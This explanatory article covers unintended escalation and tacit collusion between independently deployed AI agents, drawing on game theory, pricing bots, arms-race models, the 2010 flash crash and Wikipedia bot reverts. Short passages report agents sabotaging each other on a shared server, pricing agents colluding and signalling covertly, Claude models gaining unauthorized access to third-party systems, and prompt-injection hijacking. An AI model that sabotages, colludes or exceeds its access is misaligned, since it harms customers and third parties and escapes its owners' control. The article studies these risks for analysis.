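# Unintended escalation and coordination between independently deployed AI agents

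## What counts as unintended escalation or coordination between AI agents?

Unintended escalation and unintended coordination can arise when AI agents run by different parties respond to one another. In escalation, each agent's response provokes a stronger one, until the agents are damaging each other's work or drawing their owners into a dispute. Coordination is a problem when the parties are supposed to compete. For example, sellers' pricing programs may settle at high prices. Either result can happen even if nobody asked for it and each agent did what its owner told it to do. Both problems are older than AI. Cold War strategists studied how states get into wars that neither side wants, and economists have long studied how a few sellers can stop undercutting each other without making a deal.

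### Agents and the parties behind them

An AI agent is a program that observes, decides and acts on its own over many steps, towards a goal somebody has set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a cycle in which the program plans a step, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the result and starts again. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no such cycle. Most agents now coming into use plan with a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text. But self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation run through the same cycle, and it is useful to count them as agents too, because much of the evidence about interacting programs comes from trading and pricing software that has no language model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond,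 Chan and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that the line between an agent and an "AI system" is not always clear. It calls the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts its principal.

Agents are independently deployed when different parties build or run them, or when one party runs several without coordinating them, so that no common plan covers how they will interact. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company's purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000 and negotiates for several days with suppliers' selling agents. Halfway through, someone at the company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller's side could not see the correction, and the buyer cannot undo the sale alone.

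Suppose two companies' agents share a server, both with administrator rights. One must finish a backup by six in the morning, and the other must keep a shop's website fast. The backup slows the site, so the second agent pauses the process that is overloading the disk. The first agent finds its job stopped and restarts it at a higher priority. Each step is a sensible repair, and neither agent's instructions mention a rival. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes a staged version in which agents with conflicting tasks on a shared machine resorted to sabotage.

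It is uncertain how often such meetings happen outside the laboratory. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found almost none that had deliberately connected agents across business functions, and most agents that dealt with the public had narrow jobs and strict limits. Unplanned contact was easier to find. Agents working for different employees can already meet in the same documents, calendars and code, and consumers' agents have begun to use companies' services as customers.

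### Three kinds of escalation

The vocabulary for escalation comes from the study of war. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. Because such thresholds depend on what people think, one side can cross the other's without knowing it. Between programs, a threshold may be more literal, such as the point at which an agent's response changes in kind, from retrying a stopped job to locking the account that stopped it.

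Escalation is deliberate when the actor intends to escalate, or recognises that its action may have that effect and goes ahead. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War is an example. Germany wanted to strangle the British war economy and accepted the risk of pushing neutral states towards the enemy.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately and the other sees the act as escalation, though it was not meant that way. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one target for purely practical reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles in that conflict before, saw the strike as a major escalation.

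Escalation is accidental when the actor did not intend the act at all. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. RAND warns that the three kinds of escalation are ideal types that mix in practice, as they did when this accident drew a deliberate reply.

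The distinction matters because each kind of escalation needs a different remedy. Threats can deter deliberate escalation but not inadvertent escalation, where the actor does not realise there is a choice to make and needs information. Reliable equipment and clear orders help prevent accidents. These remedies can conflict, since measures that deter an enemy may make accidents more likely.

Classifying escalation between software agents also requires deciding whose intention counts. RAND's category of accidental escalation includes cases where troops deliberately act in a way their national leaders did not intend. An agent's relationship to its principal is roughly like that of troops to their government. If a company tells its agent to move a database, and the agent locks out another company's agent to do so, the company has escalated accidentally, even if its agent acted methodically. If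 the company ordered the lockout as routine security and the other side took it for an attack, the escalation is inadvertent. This reading leaves open whether programs have intentions of their own. Reid and colleagues similarly use words such as "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects.

### Collusion with and without an agreement

Hammond and colleagues find no universal definition of collusion, but the word generally means secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate about it, as when two petrol-station owners fix a price over the telephone. It is tacit when they do not, as when each owner learns that the other matches every price cut by evening, so both stop cutting. In pricing, tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level by responding to one another's prices,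 without an agreement. The competitive level is the price at which no seller would gain from a one-time change to its own price, given what the others charge.

American law treats the two very differently. In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*, a 1993 case between cigarette makers, the U.S. Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". It also doubted that firms could manage it easily, because they have to rely on ambiguous signals that rivals misread, and an attempt to discipline one firm may well set off an outbreak of competition. Those doubts concerned human managers in an industry whose list prices went up twice a year in the late 1980s. A program that checks its rivals' prices every few minutes gets far more signals, which may or may not be enough to overcome these difficulties.

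AI agents also blur the line between explicit and tacit coordination. Reid and colleagues add a covert form, in which agents signal through their choice of words or the size and timing of their bids. If a price ending in 97 cents carries a message, it is hard to say whether the sellers have communicated. Explicit and tacit coordination can be similar even without covert signals. In pricing games run by Anthropic, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and agents without one still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

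Agents can also behave alike without responding to each other. When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model at the same moment on a software project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. This is correlated behaviour, in which many agents make the same choice because they share a model, instructions or signals. Equal prices at a single moment could result from either correlated behaviour or tacit collusion, and telling them apart requires observing how each seller responds when another changes its price.

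### A game that yields both

The standard model for this kind of situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell below, player A's points come first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A scores more by defecting, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its score from 3 to 5 by defecting.

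Repetition changes this. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability *p*, and that both players cooperate until the other defects and then defect for ever. A player who keeps to the rule expects 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. One who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping to the rule pays at least as well when

3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* ≥ 1/2.

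Lasting cooperation is therefore also an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 50%. Endless mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the players reach.

Whether cooperation is welcome depends on who the players are. If they are armed states, cooperating means holding fire, and 3 points each is peace, but if they are sellers, it means keeping prices up, and the same score is collusion at the expense of customers, who do not appear in the table. The same rule can also produce either steady cooperation or a feud, even though it contains no instruction to feud. Suppose each player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. Both score 3 points a round until one of them defects by mistake. The other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it back in the round after, and from then on they take turns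 scoring 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5 each.

Conflict and collusion are worth studying together because both arise from agents' reaction rules, by which each agent's next action depends on what it sees the other do. The outcome comes from the two rules combined, so an inspector would not find it in either agent's instructions alone. Whether a small disturbance grows or dies out depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one pass through both rules multiplies it. Real agents have more than two options and seldom know the other side's payoffs, so the two-option game can help us reason about their behavior but does not forecast it. The game also hides the fact that owners lose from a feud and will want to stop it, whereas, as Reid and colleagues observe, a company whose agent colludes typically benefits.

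### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of interacting agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal, and conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, such as in a market.

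Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with a driving test. One language model had learned to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, following a US convention, and another to the left, following an Indian one. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experimenters chose conventions that clash, so the result shows that hidden conventions can cause failures, but not how often they would. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals and which greater ability may make worse.

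Their "conflict" is broader than escalation. It covers any outcome where somebody could be better off without anyone being worse off. Mutual defection at 1 point each qualifies, and so does a lake that several fleets have quietly emptied of fish. Escalation also requires hostility to grow and cross a threshold.

### Where "unintended" stops

An outcome is unintended when none of the principals whose agents produced it either sought it or foresaw and accepted it. Three cases are hard to classify under this definition.

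An agent that attacks on its owner's orders is escalating deliberately, but the exchange that follows may grow beyond what anyone intended. A 2025 essay from SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, imagines two states with cyber agents, one attacking and one defending. Each agent learns that more aggressive behaviour gets results faster, until both sides are mounting attacks with real-world consequences. The states ordered an intrusion and a defence, but neither ordered an exchange of that size, so the growth beyond their orders counts as unintended escalation. An agent can also cause harm beyond its orders without any exchange with another agent. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents, found in its records of cyber evaluations, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to third parties. Such a break-in would become escalation between agents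 only if another agent responded to it.

Hijacking differs because someone wants the result. An outsider plants instructions in text that an agent will read, and the agent follows them. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. When the attacker controls events throughout, this is a security breach, and SIPRI rightly separates it from harm that needs no attacker. But an attacker may only start the conflict. For example, a forged message might lead agent A to cut off agent B, and the two agents might keep retaliating under their own rules after the attacker leaves. Neither owner intended the retaliation, and deleting the forged message would not end it, so it makes sense to count the forgery as an attack and the retaliation as unintended escalation.

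The most awkward case is a designer who foresaw the outcome and did nothing. RAND counts escalation as deliberate when decision-makers recognise that an act could escalate a conflict and judge it worth doing anyway. If they consider the risk but badly misjudge it, the escalation may still be inadvertent. As UN forces drove into North Korea in 1950, the Americans considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the idea. China then entered the war, and RAND classes the episode as inadvertent. By analogy, a designer who has read that pricing programs sometimes collude, but sincerely thinks it unlikely in this market, has not intended the collusion that follows. If the designer then sees margins climb, works out that the program has stopped undercutting because rivals match every cut, and leaves it running, the high prices are intended from that day. The collusion is still tacit, because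 the sellers have not communicated with each other. Prices look the same before and after the designer works this out, so an investigator would need records of what the designer knew and when. A company that profits from the arrangement has little reason to keep them.

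## How can two sensible programs drive each other to extremes?

In the spring of 2011, a biology lab at Berkeley needed a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, while two sellers offered new ones, the cheaper for $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Michael Eisen, the head of the lab, described watching both sellers' prices climb day after day in a regular pattern.

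Once a day the first seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the second, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Eisen thought both rules made business sense. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook probably did not have it and counted on its better customer ratings to win a sale. Its markup would then cover the price of buying a copy elsewhere.

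### The arithmetic of the fly book

Multiplying the two factors gives the loop gain:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

Each daily pass therefore raised both prices by almost 27%. Bordeebook's copy stood at $2,198,177.95 at the start, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. One pass takes that to $2.79 million and a second to $3.54 million, which matches the price Eisen saw. After ten passes it is

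$2,198,177.95 × 1.2684¹⁰ ≈ $23.7 million,

the peak that Eisen recorded on 18 April. Eisen had only the prices to go on and had to guess at the motives, but a fit this close leaves little doubt about the rules. The same sum also works backwards. From an ordinary price of $135, the two programs would have needed about 41 passes to reach $2.2 million, so it is quite possible that nobody at either firm had looked at the listing for six weeks.

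On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. This reset the starting point, but the gain could still have been above 1. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price was back up to $237.19 on 23 April. The old factors would have taken bordeebook's copy to about $349 in four daily passes, so the climb had slowed but not stopped.

Changing either seller's rule could have stopped the price rise. If only profnath had changed its rule, it would have had to charge less than 1/1.270589, or about 79%, of bordeebook's price. If only bordeebook had changed its rule, it would have had to cut its markup from 27% to less than 0.17%. Neither change looks attractive to the seller making it, and if each rule simply multiplies the other seller's price, a combined multiplier below 1 sends prices sliding towards zero instead. A ceiling on either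 price would have been simpler, but Eisen noted that neither program had such a sanity check.

If bordeebook had instead added a flat $30 to profnath's price, the gain would have been 0.9983 and prices would eventually have levelled off. But profnath's price *p* would have settled where *p* = 0.9983 × (*p* + 30), at about $17,600. A gain just under 1 guarantees that prices settle, but not that they settle at a sensible level.

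### Two rules and one product

The same reasoning covers any two agents that respond to each other. The slope of a reaction rule is the amount by which an agent changes its action when the other changes its own by one unit. If A's rule has slope *s* and B's has slope *r*, a disturbance of size *d* comes back as *s* × *r* × *d* after one pass, and as (*s* × *r*)ⁿ × *d* after *n* passes. It dies out if the product is below 1 and grows if the product is above 1. (If one slope is negative, the disturbance changes sign on every pass, and only the size of the product matters.)

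An agent that answers every move with one 1.5 times as large has a slope of 1.5. With a partner whose slope is 0.6, the gain is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and a disturbance of 10 shrinks to 9, then 8.1. With a partner whose slope is 0.8, the gain is 1.2, and the same disturbance grows to 12, then 14.4. The first agent is identical in both cases, so its owner could test it for months with one partner and learn little about what would happen with the other. Slopes can also change with the level of activity, so a loop may absorb small disturbances and amplify large ones.

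### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, reached the same condition while trying to describe the causes of war. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* set out the two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − α*x* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − β*y* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' levels of arms, and the left of each equation is the rate at which that level changes. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side responds to the other's arms, while α and β measure the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own. The constants *g* and *h* represent standing grievances and are negative when a side is content.

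The first side stops adding arms when *x* = (*k*/α)*y* + *g*/α, and the second when *y* = (*l*/β)*x* + *h*/β. These are reaction rules with slopes *k*/α and *l*/β. The product of the slopes is below 1 exactly when αβ > *kl*, which is Richardson's condition for a stable balance.

When the condition fails, even two contented sides can enter an arms race. Let *k* = *l* = 3, α = β = 2 and *g* = *h* = −10. The balance point is then 10 units of arms each. At 11 each, both sides add arms at a rate of 33 − 22 − 10 = 1, and the rate rises from there. At 9 each, both disarm. Richardson suspected that people often mistake defensiveness, represented by *k* and *l*, for aggressive intentions.

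Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, treating the two alliances as equally reactive. The combined budget rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, with the yearly increase growing from £5.6 million to £50.3 million. The yearly increases lie close to a straight line when plotted against the combined budget, which implies that *k* exceeded α by about 0.73 a year. The line reaches zero increase at a budget of about £195 million, so on this reading the alliances were barely past the tipping point in 1909.

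Four data points are weak evidence, and Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains why a good fit proves little. Budgets can also grow exponentially because of domestic arms industries, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Most surveys of later work have found only limited evidence that military spending follows stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to follow them from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern appears to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

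The equations also assume that neither side chooses among options or considers what its own build-up will provoke. Neither side has a budget, so arms can grow forever, whereas a real state might go bankrupt first. Richardson's 1951 article *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* calls the treatment "a caricature", and Smith quotes another of Richardson's remarks, that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". This seriously limits the equations as a model of governments, but they describe a pricing program with a fixed rule almost literally.

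Smith also mentions that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair is stable, which matters when many parties deploy agents. Suppose each of three agents responds to each of the others with slope 0.6. Any two of them have a loop gain of 0.36, so each pair is stable. But if all three raise their activity by 1, each sees two increases and responds with an increase of 1.2, and the next round brings 1.44. Testing the agents in pairs would not reveal this instability.

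### Acting on old readings

A low gain is not always enough, because agents often act on outdated readings. Suppose two companies' agents rent servers for a shared pool, and the pool falls 80 servers short. At each step, each agent cautiously orders a quarter of the shortfall it sees, or hands back a quarter of any surplus. If their readings are current, together they halve the gap at each step, from 80 to 40, 20 and 10.

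If the readings are instead three steps old, the agents do nothing until the shortfall shows up in them. Each agent then orders 20 servers, which cuts the gap to 40 at step 4, and another 20, which closes it at step 5. But their readings still show 80 missing, so together they order 40 more at each of the next two steps. The table gives the shortfall at every second step, with surpluses as negative numbers. Readers can work out the steps in between by taking the latest gap and subtracting half of the gap three steps before it, or a quarter if only one agent is running.

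| Step | One agent alone | Both agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −80 |
| 9 | −25 | −100 |
| 11 | −30 | −40 |
| 13 | −20 | 60 |
| 15 | −5 | 120 |

A single agent overshoots by 30 servers and then settles. Two agents swing from a shortage of 80 to a surplus of 100 and back to a shortage of 120, and the swings keep growing. Either company could have tested its own agent with the same delay and found nothing seriously wrong.

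The loop delay is the time before an agent can see the effect of its own last action. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), a study of two agents managing a mobile network, explains the overshoot in the same way: an agent keeps stepping in one direction until its latest steps appear in its readings. This explanation applies to agents that add a correction to the current state. The booksellers' programs instead set each price outright as a multiple of the other, so a longer delay would only have slowed the climb.

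People make the same mistake. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, compares it to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. Sterman analysed 11 runs of a game in which four players, as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, pass orders for beer up a chain and wait weeks for delivery. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and stayed there. But the factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, stocks swung between unfilled orders and surplus, and the teams' costs averaged ten times what a well-tuned ordering rule could achieve. On average, the players took account of only about a third of the beer they had ordered but not yet received.

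The remedy in the game is to count orders that have been placed but not yet filled. An agent in the server pool can count its own pending orders, but it has no record of the other company's.

Delay can also destabilize the balance even when Richardson's condition, αβ > *kl*, holds. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) proved that if each side responds late to both its own arsenal and the other's, the balance is stable only while the delay stays below a threshold. They also found that an earlier calculation had put the threshold three times too high. For two identical sides, the threshold is π/(2(α + *k*)). With α = 2 and *k* = 1 per year, the loop gain is only a quarter, yet a delay of more than about 0.52 years makes the arsenals oscillate.

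### One mistake between two copycats

A single error can also start a cycle of retaliation that neither side's rule can end, as it did for the two prisoner's dilemma players who each copied the other's last move. Their rule, tit-for-tat, won both of the computer tournaments that political scientist Robert Axelrod ran for the repeated game. The table below keeps the same payoffs but adds a second mistake, so that A slips in round 2 and B in round 6.

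| Round | A | B | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | **defects by mistake** | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 6 | defects | **defects by mistake** | 1, 1 |
| 7 | defects | defects | 1, 1 |

After the first slip, the defection passes back and forth undiminished, so the loop gain is in effect exactly 1. The second slip makes both programs defect in every round from round 6 until another error occurs. If the second slip had instead been A cooperating in round 6, the defections would have ended.

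To find the long-run average, suppose each player makes the wrong move with a small probability *e* in each round, small enough that we can ignore two errors in the same round. The pair is always in one of three patterns: steady cooperation, alternating retaliation or steady defection. An error by either player moves the pair from steady cooperation or steady defection to alternation, so each of these changes has probability 2*e* a round. From alternation, one player's error restores steady cooperation and the other's leads to steady defection, each with probability *e*.

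In the long run, moves into and out of each pattern must balance. Alternation is therefore twice as common as either of the others, and the shares are a quarter, a half and a quarter. Alternation pays each player 2.5 a round on average, so the overall average is

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

*Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) gives the general result, which is the mean of the four payoffs, (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4.

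The result does not depend on the error rate, so making errors rarer only delays the damage. At one error per thousand moves, the first comes after about 500 rounds on average, and a short trial may well miss it. More forgiving rules do better. If the players are sellers keeping prices up, their customers gain from the errors.

### Would an intelligent agent notice?

All of these agents follow simple rules. A more intelligent agent, it seems, would have recognised the loop and stopped, at least in the fly-book case. Both prices were public, and Eisen spotted the pattern within about two days by reloading a web page. An AI agent with the price history and an instruction to look for oddities could surely do the same.

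Other loops are harder to see. To spot one, an agent needs a record of what the other side did and when, covering several passes through the loop. An agent in the server pool sees only the total. The agents in Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's network had no channel for learning that the other existed. They followed simple rules, though, so we can't tell from the experiment what a cleverer agent would have worked out.

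The agent must then infer that it is causing part of what it sees. Sterman's players included MIT students and senior executives, and they could see one another's stock on the board. Most still blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. A program might do better than people playing for an hour or two. One way to check is to stop acting for longer than the loop delay and see whether the swings shrink. But an agent whose job is to keep a service running may fail to do so while it waits.

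A program must also judge why the other side is defecting. In the tit-for-tat quarrel, A could restore peace in round 4 by cooperating when its rule calls for retaliation. A would lose 2 points once and then gain half a point a round on average. This works only if B's defection traces back to A's own mistake. If B is exploiting A, cooperating earns nothing and encourages B to keep defecting. Au and Nau's *Accident or Intention* presents a method for telling whether an odd move was deliberate or noise, which suggests that programs can make this judgment but need a separate mechanism for it.

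An agent that understands the loop may still have a reason to stay in it. Once Eisen and colleagues could predict both prices, they began thinking about how to exploit them. A seller effectively sets both prices if its rival always charges 1.27 times as much. That seller might well let prices climb to the most profitable level and stop there.

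## What happened when trading programs and editing bots met?

The booksellers' programs set an absurd price for a single book, and nobody had to pay it. Programs written by different people have also interacted on a far larger scale, in the American financial markets on 6 May 2010 and on Wikipedia over many years. Detailed records of both cases survive, but researchers still disagree about how the programs affected one another.

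### The flash crash, minute by minute

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on the crash about five months later. Traders were already nervous that day. In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the report, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) blamed this on worsening economic news from Europe and noted that sellers were struggling to find buyers by mid-afternoon.

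At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so its price follows the stock market as a whole. The program was set to sell 9% of the contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

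High-frequency traders, firms that use programs to buy and sell within seconds and try to hold very little, were among the first buyers. Arbitrageurs also bought E-minis and at the same time sold the underlying shares, or funds that track them, which spread the selling to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon began trading contracts with each other. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holding hardly changed.

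By 2:45:28 the sell program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini's price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that point the Chicago exchange's computers halted E-mini trading for five seconds. The halt guards against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The safeguard applied when such a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a per cent. During the halt traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. Prices steadied at 2:45:33 and began to rise. By 3:08 they were nearly back to their level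 before the drop.

Individual shares had more extreme price swings. After 2:45, sell orders for some of them, including many stop orders from ordinary investors, still found few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

The five-second halt, an early example of a circuit breaker, may have ended the crash. The timing fits, and the sell program still had more than half its order to fill when the recovery began. But the price might have fallen far enough to attract buyers even without the halt, and one episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

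### Did the trading programs feed on one another?

The sell program's rule made a feedback loop possible. Kyle (2014) pointed out in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that fast traders raised the trading volume by passing contracts back and forth, and the program sold faster when volume rose.

Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, counting the program's own sale. One extra contract sold then adds *m* to the volume, and the program sells 0.09 × *m* more contracts in the next minute, which is the loop's gain. If *m* is 5, the gain is 0.45 and the extra selling fades, but each extra contract still leads the program to sell about 0.8 others earlier than it otherwise would. If *m* is above 11, the selling accelerates every minute until the order runs out. *m* can't be calculated from the totals in the joint report, so the loop may have been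 a minor factor or a large one.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) also tested whether the fast traders behaved unusually that day, using confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the accounts on each side. Fast traders tended to buy in the same second that prices rose and sell in the same second that they fell, and this pattern was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Slower middlemen usually did the opposite, buying during small dips, but their pattern changed during the crash.

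Fast and slow middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, while the order was to sell 75,000. This supports an explanation that doesn't need a loop. If someone sells far more than the middlemen can or will hold, the price has to drop until it attracts other buyers.

The finding makes it unlikely that fast traders set off the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour, but it does not show that they were harmless. The booksellers' programs never changed their rules either. The same selling into a falling price may do little on a quiet day but a lot of damage when a huge order is already pushing the price down.

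The sell program's role is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders that would trade immediately against standing offers to buy. The economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were of this type. They also argued that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and the main S&P 500 fund may have broken down.

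In 2015, American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from home in London, with spoofing the E-mini market, which means placing orders one intends to cancel. His large sell orders made it look as if more people wanted to sell than really did. The authorities alleged that these orders contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea establishes that there was manipulation, but not how much of the fall resulted from it. Even if his orders helped start the fall, other people's programs deepened it by following their own rules, and nobody has shown that their owners wanted that.

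Chilton said in 2010 that there was "no one culprit", and this still seems right. The crash is good evidence that trading programs can together spread and speed up a fall in prices, but much weaker evidence that the fall would not have happened without their reactions to one another.

### Wikipedia's bots

A Wikipedia bot is a program that makes routine edits from its own account, usually written and run by a volunteer. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined all edits to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's work by restoring an earlier version of a page. Over the ten years, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. The figure for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese.

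These averages are weak evidence by themselves, because bots edit far more than people do. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. They had better evidence in how evenly the reverts went back and forth. Among English-edition pairs with more than five reverts between them, 52% of bot pairs fell into the two more balanced groups, compared with 42% of human pairs. Bots typically took about a month to respond, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that bots disagreed in this way because their owners had no formal way to coordinate.

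The study received a lot of press coverage, which surprised two researchers who had worked with Wikipedia's bots for years. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, pointed out that the English edition had had a Bot Approvals Group since 2004, and that bots needed its permission for each task. Their reply began with a case from March 2013, when Wikipedia had just moved the links between language versions of the same article into a central database. Addbot removed the old copies of these links, undoing 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. It had approval and there were no major objections, even though the episode looks like the worst bot attack on record.

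News stories had portrayed two other bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, as opponents. Both repaired redirects, the pages that send a reader from an alternative title to the right article. In February 2009 somebody renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States by putting spaces around the dash, and Xqbot updated an old redirect to match. Later that year somebody else removed the spaces, so DarknessBot changed the redirect back. This counts as a revert by the standard definition because it restored the redirect page to exactly what it had been before Xqbot's edit. But the two bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and their edits differed because people had changed the article's title.

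To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts of one bot by another from seven language editions between 2001 and 2016. Of these, 561,936 were in encyclopedia articles. In 93.9% of the article cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page. The median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days. Maintenance of redirects and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. They estimated that at most 4% of these reverts were genuine conflict, and more probably about 0.5%, or some 3,000 reverts in 16 years.

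The two studies agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintain links between languages, and they expected it to have ended when the central database took over those links. But they seem to have followed each pair of bots across all articles, whereas Geiger and Halfaker looked for replies on the same page. If A corrects B on one page and B corrects A on another, this would count as a balanced exchange under the first method but not as an exchange under the second.

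The re-analysis also has a weakness, because Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts mainly by the notes that bots attach to their edits. Developers write these notes in advance, so they can misdescribe what a bot actually did. For example, a malfunctioning bot called CyberBot II deleted parts of references while still labeling its edits as rescuing sources. Geiger and Halfaker also checked random samples of the actual edits, which should have caught most such errors. Both were long-standing Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it, so they were not quite neutral judges of how well Wikipedia controls its bots. However, the 62-day median and the scarcity of replies don't depend on how anyone classified the reverts, and both fit maintenance much better than conflict.

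### The fights that were real

Some bots did repeatedly undo each other's edits. Mathbot kept lists of mathematics topics and wrote its links in a long form. FrescoBot shortened links of that form every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. The two bots made 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. Their developers didn't really disagree about what the lists should look like.

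In July 2016, a bug in CyberBot II led to a much faster series of reverts. The bot was removing parts of references, and another bot, AnomieBOT, kept repairing them. One article went through 41 reverts in four days, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. After other editors complained, the developer switched CyberBot II off and fixed it.

In a third case, administrators renamed a category of video games and told Cydebot to move the articles, but forgot to change an old redirect that RussBot relied on. RussBot moved the articles back, and the two bots kept undoing each other's moves until RussBot's developer spotted the problem.

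These fights wasted effort but did not escalate, because each bot made the same edit every time, no matter how often the other had undone it. The loop gain was effectively 1, as with the two copycats in the prisoner's dilemma. Under the usual classification, the fights were mostly miscoordination, since the developers had compatible goals.

A log of programs undoing each other's work is poor evidence of conflict, because the same entry can come from a bot fight, a change of policy or two bots tidying up after people. Repeated, quick reversals on the same page are better evidence, but somebody still has to find out what each program was supposed to do.

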